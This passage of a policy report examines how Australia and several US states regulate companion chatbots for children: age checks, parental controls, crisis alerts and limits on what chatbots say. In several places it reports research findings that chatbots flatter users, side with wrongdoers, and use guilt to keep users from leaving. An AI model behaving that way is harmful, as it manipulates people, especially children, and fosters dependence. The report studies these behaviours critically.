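| 9 September 2025 | She registers six more, including those that cover companion chatbots |
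| 9 March 2026 | The six codes take effect |

The first drafts were due in December 2024, but the Commissioner granted several extensions at the industry's request. Companion chatbots were one of her main concerns about the last six codes. The associations' measures for them did not cover companion features inside social media, messaging or gaming services, so a child could have had fewer protections when using the same AI companion in a messaging app than on a dedicated website. She wrote to the associations about the gap in June, and they returned final drafts in July.

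Under the registered codes, an operator whose chatbot could produce restricted material must prevent it from doing so or check users' ages. The operator chooses how to check, and the codes don't require government ID, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). Companion services must also provide crisis and mental health information. CADE's *Australia introduces landmark /online Safety Code* describes how the code for messaging and gaming services sorts these services into three tiers by risk, with the strictest duties for the highest tier. A platform with a companion chatbot must also assess the chatbot's own risk of producing restricted material.

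The codes do less about children's emotional attachment to chatbots. They require the operator of an AI girlfriend that writes sexual scenes to stop the scenes or keep children out, but their list of restricted material does not cover a chatbot telling a lonely 12-year-old every night that it misses her.

eSafety enforces the codes against systemic failures and does not pursue each case in which a child sees something unsuitable. A company can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it disobeys a direction to comply, so it would normally get an order to fix the problem first. eSafety made chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material one of its first priorities for 2026. It has already enforced a related standard on illegal material against a British company whose "nudify" service enabled people to create child sexual exploitation material (AEI's *Australian regulator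 takes aim at chatbots*).

The best evidence on companion chatbots in Australia comes from another eSafety power, the power to demand answers from companies about safety. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It found that all except Character.AI failed to direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

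After receiving the notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia and Nomi promised further age checks. Chai began charging for chats that had been free, which may keep out some children but isn't a reliable test of age. The companies were also preparing for the codes, and Character.AI faced lawsuits in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the codes achieved.

Australia has decided to replace the codes. An official review found that the existing system, including industry codes, had provided important protections but was no longer enough, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. On 25 November 2026 parliament passed a law that makes platforms find and reduce foreseeable risks themselves. It takes effect in a year, so the six codes will have been in force for less than two years. The new law bars AI chatbots from building emotional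 intimacy with children, as Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*. It also raises the maximum fine to A$109 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, and lets users sue.

### How well industry rules work

A company acting alone can move much faster than a regulator. Character.AI gave itself 27 days to end open-ended chats for teenagers, while Australia's companion chatbot rules took 20 months from the Commissioner's first request to the day they applied. Companies lose most of that speed when several associations have to agree on a text and satisfy a regulator.

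Company rules can also cross borders. Character.AI announced its ban for the whole platform, whereas Chub AI's withdrawal protected children only in Australia. In the United States, legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much, and recommends industry standards, parental controls and narrower legal safeguards. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, but her concern about compliance is still reasonable, especially for small operators.

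Industry's technical knowledge is also valuable because developers can see how children use their products and which safeguards fail, while outsiders often can't. Some measures in the Australian codes came from practices that large platforms already followed. But this knowledge doesn't give companies a reason to restrict their products. The associations' drafts left companion features in messaging apps and social media without adequate rules, and the regulator pressed them to close the gap.

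A company often has a reason not to restrict its own chatbot. In a Stanford study of sycophancy cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, people came to trust flattering AI more and wanted to keep using it. Users may therefore spend less time and money on a chatbot if its operator makes it less flattering. Ambrose advises policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but voluntary rules look least promising here, because the company would be limiting something its users like.

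A company can also reverse its own rules. Google excluded children under 13 from Gemini, then decided to admit them, and Meta plans to bring back AI characters for teenagers. Either change might benefit children, but parents had no vote on it and no right to advance notice. A registered code is harder to abandon because companies need the regulator's approval to change it.

The most consistent weakness is in checking whether companies do what they promise. Reporters and campaigners uncovered many of the failures in company policies, and eSafety learned that two companion services had no safety staff only because it had the legal power to ask. In November 2026 Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the technical skill and legal power to examine the systems themselves (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls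 for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). The September draft of Australia's new law, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), included one such power, which would let the Commissioner and approved researchers test a service by opening accounts under false identities. An investigator could, for example, pose as a 13-year-old and read the chatbot's replies.

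## Age checks and parental controls

An operator needs some idea which users are children before it can give them a safer chatbot or block them. The next question is how much a parent may see and change. If the operator mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, she gets the adult chatbot, and her parents may have no settings to adjust.

### Ways to find out a user's age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which a sign-up page asks for a date of birth. It collects very little data, but a child can easily get past it by entering an earlier date. It was Character.AI's main method until early 2026.

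Age estimation relies on evidence other than the age a user gives. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from account information and behaviour (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new prediction may move an account from the adult version to the teenage one, and that the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

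Other systems estimate age from a selfie, using software trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs on visa photographs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of about three years. An error of that size makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, though newer programs may do better. An operator can compensate by accepting only faces that look 25 or older, but must then ask many people in their early twenties for other proof of age.

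A government identity document gives an exact date of birth. The company doing the check can compare the photo on the document with a live picture of the user, to stop a child from using a parent's driving licence. This method is hard to fool, but it collects the most sensitive data and doesn't work for people without ID, including many teenagers.

California has chosen a different method, in which a parent states the child's age once, on the child's phone or computer.

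### California's device signal

California enacted AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) has the original text. The legislature has since amended it, and the current wording is in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). The system works as follows:

1. When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating system asks an adult for the age or birth date of the device's main user.
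2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's operator must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operator must treat the bracket as the "primary indicator" of the user's age.
5. If the operator has clear and convincing information of its own that the user is a different age, it must use that instead.

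The law treats an operator that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the operator ignores it. The aim is to stop companies from deliberately ignoring the children who use their apps, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026).

However, the law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that nobody has to check the age the adult enters. AB 1043 therefore still relies on self-declaration, but a parent declares the age once instead of a child declaring it in every app. That should help a good deal when a parent sets up the phone, but a child who sets up her own can still claim to be an adult.

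The signal also describes the device's main user, so a six-year-old who talks to a chatbot on her mother's phone will appear to be an adult. AB 1043 makes nobody liable for that. Children who use a chatbot only in a web browser may send no signal, because legislators dropped a plan to extend the system to browsers and websites. The law covers apps on phones, computers and other general-purpose devices, so it doesn't apply to talking toys. It also exempts operating systems whose licences let anyone copy and modify them.

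Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to add the age question to devices already in use. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but a company that makes a good-faith effort isn't liable for a wrong age signal.

AB 1043 gives parents no control over a chatbot beyond setting their child's age. An earlier version included parental controls, but the state Senate removed them, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). California added controls for companion chatbots a year later, in SB 1119.

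SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that checks ages can use the device signal and fall back on the age determination under California's law on addictive social media feeds. An operator that skips the check can't unlock the settings reserved for parents unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. Skipping the check is good for privacy and might suit a homework app, but the operator of a large general chatbot is unlikely to choose it, because adult customers would lose the memory feature and face daily time limits.

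### Laws that require operators to estimate age

Most American chatbot laws don't require operators to check whether a user is a minor when nothing suggests it. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. Most of them apply their special protections for minors when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This is broader than COPPA's actual knowledge standard, since a user who complains about her ninth-grade teacher has given the operator reason to know.

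Colorado and Georgia also require chatbot operators to estimate users' ages. Colorado's governor signed its law on 29 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators there must use "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods to estimate the age of everyone who uses the chatbot, with or without an account, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

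The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, explain what those phrases mean. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on them for 26 October. Under the draft, an operator can't rely on self-declaration alone or make government ID the only way to prove age. It must use device signals where the law provides them, and must reconsider its estimate when new evidence appears. It can't treat someone as an adult just because a check was inconclusive.

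The draft also lists signs that an operator has wilfully disregarded a user's age. One is a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date. Another is ignoring clues in what users type, such as repeated mentions of high school or descriptions of a parent in which the user is clearly the child.

Georgia's age-check duty is much narrower. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires an age check only before a user enters a feature or mode that may generate sexually explicit content, and the method must be proportionate to the risk. Georgia's other protections for minors mostly apply when the operator knew or reasonably should have known that the user was a minor, or when it markets the chatbot to minors. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026), and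 it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

California is also moving away from the actual knowledge standard. SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with broader ones. But the removal of the old duties is not delayed, while most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, so minors in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

### How often the checks go wrong

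Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults. It will also miss 10,000 minors.

The smaller the share of users who are minors, the more adults the classifier inconveniences for each minor it finds. If only 2% of users are minors, the same classifier flags 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are adults.

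The operator can also make the classifier stricter, so that it catches, for example, 95% of minors but wrongly flags 10% of adults. With the original numbers of minors and adults, the number of missed minors falls from 10,000 to 5,000, while the number of wrongly flagged adults rises from 45,000 to 90,000. The stricter classifier wrongly flags nine more adults for each extra minor it catches.

In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. If that means 12% of minors, 120,000 of every million minors on ChatGPT would get the adult version. Staff were worried about this error because the company was planning a mode that could write erotica. Mistaking a minor for an adult matters much more when the adult version includes sexual content than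 when it differs mainly in tone. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

Age checks can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version of ChatGPT and objected to handing over more personal information to get out. OpenAI sends them to Persona, an outside company, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. TechRadar's examples can't show how common the problem is.

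Adults wrongly flagged as minors have a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version usually doesn't. An operator that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will therefore hear mostly about the flagged adults, and may respond by setting the classifier to flag fewer users.

Colorado's draft rules would produce better figures. Each year, operators would have to report how many users they first classed as adults and later found to be minors, and how many they first classed as minors and later found to be adults. These figures would still leave out minors the operator never identified. Measuring how often the system misses minors requires testing it on people whose ages are already known. The draft also needs a correction, because the first report is due on 1 July 2027 but must cover all of 2027.

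### The privacy objection

An operator usually has to check adults' ages too in order to identify the children among its users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argues that nobody should have to provide or verify their age to use the internet. In July 2026, EFF withdrew its opposition to the bill amending AB 1043 after legislators removed browsers and websites from the bill. But in *A.B. 1856*, the letter announcing the decision, Alajaji (2026) says EFF still has fundamental concerns about AB 1043's constitutionality and its effects on privacy and security.

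Identity documents pose the most obvious risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, warned Georgia's governor in its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) that companies holding IDs or biometric data become targets for hackers. CCIA has a financial interest, since its members would have to pay for the checks, but the danger is real. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals over age. Some people had submitted their IDs because an age check had gone wrong.

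Georgia's law addresses part of this problem by limiting age checks to sexually explicit features and banning operators from selling the data or using it for anything else. Operators can keep the data for 24 hours or another period that the law permits, whichever is longer, so the time limit is weaker than it first appears.

Estimation avoids collecting documents, but it can mean analysing everyone's behaviour. Under Colorado's draft, operators are expected to look for clues to age in conversations, where people also discuss their health, marriages and debts. The operator's software already processes these messages to answer them, but searching them for personal characteristics is a further use. Under the draft, operators may collect only what they need for the check and may not use it for anything else.

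The Future of Privacy Forum has asked Colorado for flexible age-estimation rules that work with other systems (FPF, 2026). The industry group NetChoice asks for practical methods that protect privacy and free expression in its *Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026). Zero-knowledge proofs, one of the methods on Colorado's list, may help. This cryptographic technique lets a user prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday to the chatbot's operator. Someone must already have verified her age, however, so the technique doesn't help an adult who has no documents.

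The device signal is less intrusive because it contains only an age bracket, and AB 1043 bans companies from sharing it for unrelated purposes or requesting it when no law requires them to. Any app that requests the signal can still learn which users are children, which a dishonest operator could exploit. But showing a passport to use a chatbot raises a much stronger privacy objection than sending a bracket that a parent typed in. It seems sensible to use the bracket for ordinary chat and save stronger checks for features that could seriously harm a child.

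### What a parent can change

Parental controls usually depend on linking a parent's account to the child's, which lets the parent manage some of the child's settings. ChatGPT offers this for teenagers, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains. A parent with a linked account can set quiet hours, change selected settings and receive safety notifications in a limited range of high-risk situations. ChatGPT automatically places users in the teenage version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

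From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require companion chatbots that allow child users to start with persistent memory and push notifications off and time limits on. Only a parent can change these defaults, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16, but the law doesn't require that option for 16- and 17-year-olds.

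Persistent memory lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in new ones. This makes the chatbot more useful, but it can also make the chatbot seem more like a friend and carry an earlier conversation about self-harm into a new one. The rule is looser from age 16. Operators may let older teenagers reopen a saved chat if the operators don't use saved chats to build a lasting profile. Operators may even turn memory on by default if they have effective safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from returning to topics they have identified as risky.

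Colorado's draft rules give children more control. Memory and the use of a child's data for training are off by default, but the child can change both settings. Operators must also offer tools to parents. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the law's sponsors describe parental controls as a requirement for chatbots that children under 13 can use, but the draft rule applies to parents of all minors. Georgia requires tools for "a minor or parent", which seems to let the operator choose between them.

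| | California | Colorado | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Device signal, or child protections for everyone | Estimate every user's age | Only before sexually explicit features |
| Memory for children | Off, with an exception from age 16 | Off at first (draft rule) | No default |
| Who can change settings | Parent, for the main defaults | Child and parent (draft rule) | Child or parent |
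| Start date | 1 July 2027 for most duties | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

California's SB 1119 has the unusual advantage of giving the strictest settings to children whose parents do nothing, while most parental controls give those children the least protection. Parents who get involved will mostly loosen the settings, which gives teenagers a reason to cheat. A 14-year-old who wants the memory feature could open a second account, claim it is her mother's and link the two. SB 1119 doesn't specify how an operator should check that the second account belongs to a parent.

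### Crisis alerts

Under SB 1119, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent with a linked account as soon as practicable and tell the child it is doing so, provided that notifying the parent doesn't risk serious harm to the child. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect to the 988 crisis line or a similar service. An operator that offers such a service every time can therefore comply without ever alerting a parent.

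The duty to notify parents is stricter after a child has been hurt. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The duty to notify in these cases has no explicit exception for children whose homes are dangerous.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an earlier draft would have required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including financial harm and serious invasions of privacy. It would also have required them to tell parents when a child changed or disabled a control. The final law contains neither requirement.

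A good argument for keeping alerts narrow is that serious crises are rare, so even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 teenagers are in immediate danger in a given month, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would send 90 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Parents who receive false alarms may stop paying attention, and some will punish a child who was writing a sad story. But a narrow duty doesn't cover problems that build up slowly. OpenAI is voluntarily adding notifications about eating disorders, which SB 1119's rule on imminent threats would often not cover.

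### Whether parents use the controls

The best figures on take-up of optional parental controls come from social media. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told a US Senate hearing that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, so this was roughly 2% of them. Take-up may be higher for chatbots, since parents may be more worried about them and companies now promote their controls more, but it would have to be many times higher to cover most teenagers.

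Many parents also don't realise that their teenager uses chatbots, so they don't know there is anything to control. A determined child can get around the controls by logging out and opening a new account, as the Washington Post columnist did on ChatGPT. Automatic age estimation should make this workaround less effective, if it recognises the new account as a child's.

There is even less evidence on whether the controls work. OpenAI's August announcement gives no figures for how many families have linked accounts or what happened after parents received alerts. SB 1119 will require operators to promote their controls and, by 1 January 2028, to test whether children and parents can find and use them. Those tests may make the controls easier to use, but they won't measure whether the controls make children safer.

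### How much to leave to parents

Ambrose argues for leaving most decisions to parents because families want different things from technology and children have different needs. She proposes an optional "child flag" that a parent turns on once per device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block flagged users. Adults would not have to prove anything, and chatbots would not have to collect more data. She also praises the emphasis on parents in the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. The bill would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and notifications.

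Her flag resembles AB 1043's signal, but California requires the operating system to ask for an age, while a parent would have to choose to turn on the flag. That difference could matter a lot if parents are as passive as the Snapchat figures suggest.

Parents also can't realistically keep up with the engineers who design these products. A company can test a new feature on thousands of users and release it overnight. A parent sees a page of settings, perhaps on several services, and can't tell how the chatbot will behave after a two-hour conversation. Parents are well placed to decide whether their child should have a chatbot at bedtime, but not to judge whether its memory weakens its safeguards, so the operator should have to deal with that before releasing the product.

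Parental controls also depend on the parent being on the child's side. A child may be asking a chatbot about violence at home, or about being gay in a family that would throw him out. SB 1119 has an exception for alerts that could cause serious harm, but an operator will often know nothing about the parent except an email address. If the operator has doubts, referring the child to a crisis line is safer than alerting the parent. The law also allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, whatever settings a parent has chosen.

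A 16-year-old needs some privacy, even in a loving home. If she expects her parents to hear about what she types, she may stop typing it and may not tell anyone else either. SB 1119 requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may receive an alert. The warning is fair to children, but it may keep some of them quiet. OpenAI says it limits what its notifications reveal. Parents in California may still be able to see more, because SB 1119 preserves their right to request a child's personal information under the state's privacy law.

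These objections support strict defaults that work without a parent and a gradual transfer of control to the child, but they don't justify taking the controls away from parents, especially parents of young children. California ends parents' guaranteed right to block access when the child turns 16, but reserves most other settings for parents until 18. Colorado's draft would let a 17-year-old decide whether a chatbot remembers her, but it would also give a 9-year-old that choice.

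## Limits on what a chatbot may say and do with a child

Age checks and parental settings determine which version of a chatbot a child gets. Legislators have also begun to regulate how that version may talk with the child. American states have tried four approaches: requiring notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users, requiring reasonable measures against certain kinds of reply, barring companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms, and banning particular design features.

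Suppose a lonely 12-year-old tells a companion chatbot she has to go to bed, and it replies, "I'll miss you." A human friend might say the same, but the reply may also keep her online. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps. More than a third of the replies used tactics to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments with adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

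### Notices and crisis protocols

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was the first chatbot law with specific protections for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours of continuing use, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

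Before offering a companion chatbot to anyone, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish the details. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state how many referrals they make each year. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that many users are in distress or that the detector is oversensitive. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum accuracy.

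All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues counted in September require AI notices and crisis protocols, though the details differ. Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical expertise when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require hourly reminders to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

California's SB 1119 removes the state's fixed three-hour interval for notices. From July 2027, it will require operators to give a notice in language suited to children and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions".

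There is little direct evidence on whether reminders change children's attachment to chatbots or how much they use them. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminders may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to. Reminders might even worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The opinion paper reports no experiment, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026).

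The closest experimental evidence concerns labels on single messages. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel heard, but less so when the replies were labeled as AI. A notice that a chatbot is an AI might therefore weaken a bond that is still forming. It's less likely to matter to a girl who has opened the same companion app every night for months and already knows it's an AI.

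### Reasonable measures against listed replies

Most of the 12 laws also require operators to take "reasonable measures" to protect minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these measures usually target sexually explicit content, rewards that encourage endless use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help.

Under this wording, an operator breaks the law by failing to take the precautions a careful company would take, such as testing the chatbot with typical children's messages and fixing any failures. A harmful reply alone is not a violation. This standard suits language models because no developer can rule out every bad reply. However, few precedents establish what counts as reasonable in chatbot design, so operators and prosecutors may have to argue about it after a child has been hurt.

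California's SB 1119 applies the reasonable-measures standard to 14 kinds of behaviour from July 2027. Some are obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating. Many of the others concern the relationship between child and chatbot. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
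- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls.

Under the rule on emotional support, a chatbot can still comfort a boy whose dog has died, but the operator should try to prevent it from telling him to come to it whenever he is sad. Many conversations will fall between these two cases.

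SB 1119 also limits how long children can talk to companion chatbots. The default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes these default limits as unique among state laws.

The limits are easy to understand and check, but they are crude. A child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then switch to another's. The law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, an hour of algebra uses up as much of the allowance as an hour with a chatbot playing a boyfriend. Existing research doesn't show that chatbot use becomes harmful at two hours, so the figure is best seen as a cautious default that parents can adjust.

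### Bans on chatbots capable of harm

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges (Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). A company that took good precautions would still fail this test if its chatbot could foreseeably engage in such conduct.

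Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, hours after signing SB 243. He supported AB 1064's aim but wrote that its restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, Newsday reports. CCIA (2025) had asked for the veto, objecting to the bill's "vague and ambiguous definitions" and unreasonable standards for what a company should know.

Newsom's concern has a sound technical basis. If testers run *n* independent conversations and see no harmful reply, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If children then have a million similar conversations a day, about 100 of them could include a harmful reply. Since the developer can foresee such replies, a literal reading of AB 1064 could exclude every current chatbot.

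A court might have read "foreseeably" to cover only harms that a company's own tests gave it good reason to expect. Supporters of the bill could also accept a near-ban on companion chatbots for children until companies show that the chatbots are safe. That position is easier to defend for an artificial girlfriend than for a homework helper, but a broad definition of companion chatbots can cover both.

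Connecticut's version of the test is more complicated. Tobey and colleagues say its law forbids companion chatbots for minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harms. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* also describes a foreseeability test, and lists romantic exchanges and unpredictable rewards that maximise use among the harms. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier version describes a ban on companions "capable of certain actions".

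The law Connecticut enacted on 27 May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026) opens its rules for minors with softer wording. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed conduct. Legislators therefore appear to have moved the main rule closer to a reasonable-measures test before passing it. How strict the rule is will depend partly on the industry, because a weak common practice could become the legal benchmark. The act's rules on AI companions take effect on 1 January 2027.

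### New York's banned features

New York regulates the chatbot's design most directly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October, bans features that do any of the following:

1. suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or "experiences human emotions"
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
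3. present replies as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals
4. engage in "flattery or sycophancy"
5. ask about the user's emotions, or bring them up, beyond what the user's message calls for
6. use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
7. deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations
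9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults
11. put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general chatbots. It exempts tools for research, efficiency or technical help only if they can't discuss anything else. An operator may offer the banned features only to users it has checked with an approved age-assurance method and found not to be minors. An adult who skips the check should therefore get the restricted version too.

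The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), the bill's first draft, would also have stopped chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. Legislators dropped that rule but tightened the one on flattery. The draft banned flattery only when the chatbot prioritised it over the user's safety, while the final law bans it outright.

There is some experimental support for regulating how a chatbot talks, but no comparable evidence for notices. In randomised trials with adults, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared versions of a model that its researchers had made more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including how much participants relied on the AI and felt that it understood them. Attachment grew over four weeks even as the conversations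 became less enjoyable. According to the paper, this pattern isn't necessarily harmful, because healthy human relationships also deepen after the novelty fades. Still, the trials show that a developer can change how attached people become by changing how the chatbot talks.

### The goodbye under each approach

The four approaches lead to different results when the chatbot tells the 12-year-old that it will miss her. It matters whether the operator intended the reply.

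| Approach | Example | The chatbot says it once, despite good safeguards | The operator tells it to say so at every goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and crisis protocols | SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reasonable measures | SB 1119 | Probably allowed | Probably a violation |
| Ban based on capability | AB 1064, vetoed | Probably irrelevant to the ban | Probably irrelevant to the ban |
| Ban on features | New York's law | Probably a violation | Violation |

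Under SB 243, the operator must tell a child that she is talking to AI. The operator may then let the chatbot tell her every night that it will miss her, as long as the operator sends the required reminders and has a crisis protocol.

SB 1119 comes closer to prohibiting the reply because missing someone is an emotion. The operator could argue that "I'll miss you" is a polite phrase and not "claiming" a capacity for emotion. That defence would be weak if it had written the phrase into the chatbot's instructions. Under other states' reasonable-measures laws, the result depends on whether they list emotional dependence.

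The reply is far from the self-harm and sexual content that dominated debate about AB 1064, so it would probably have been acceptable under the bill. But the girl might have lost access to the whole chatbot because of something else it could have said.

New York's wording is broader than California's because it covers features that generate replies merely "suggesting" that the chatbot feels human emotions. The reply might also imply a personal relationship or count as an emotional appeal. An operator could still argue that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature", and a court would have to decide. The chatbot can avoid the problem by wishing the child a good night.

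### Why flattery is hard to measure

SB 1119 does not define excessive sycophancy, although a draft did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the June draft, which defined a chatbot as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Under that draft, sycophancy was excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. A transcript can show the validation, but not the company's purpose or the effect on the child's autonomy.

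The enacted law instead targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is easier to apply to a transcript, but it requires a judgement about how much praise is proportionate. It is probably fine to tell a six-year-old that her drawing of a horse is wonderful, but probably not to tell a 16-year-old that a badly argued essay is brilliant. Sensible teachers might disagree about many cases in between, and a company would have to turn that judgement into a test it can run on thousands of replies.

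*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford study by Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, compared 11 AI models with people. The researchers gave the models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or illegal acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the posters to be in the wrong in all the posts chosen, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

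The study's 49% gap between models and people is relative, so if people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60. Its findings on how flattery affects people who have quarrelled come from three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

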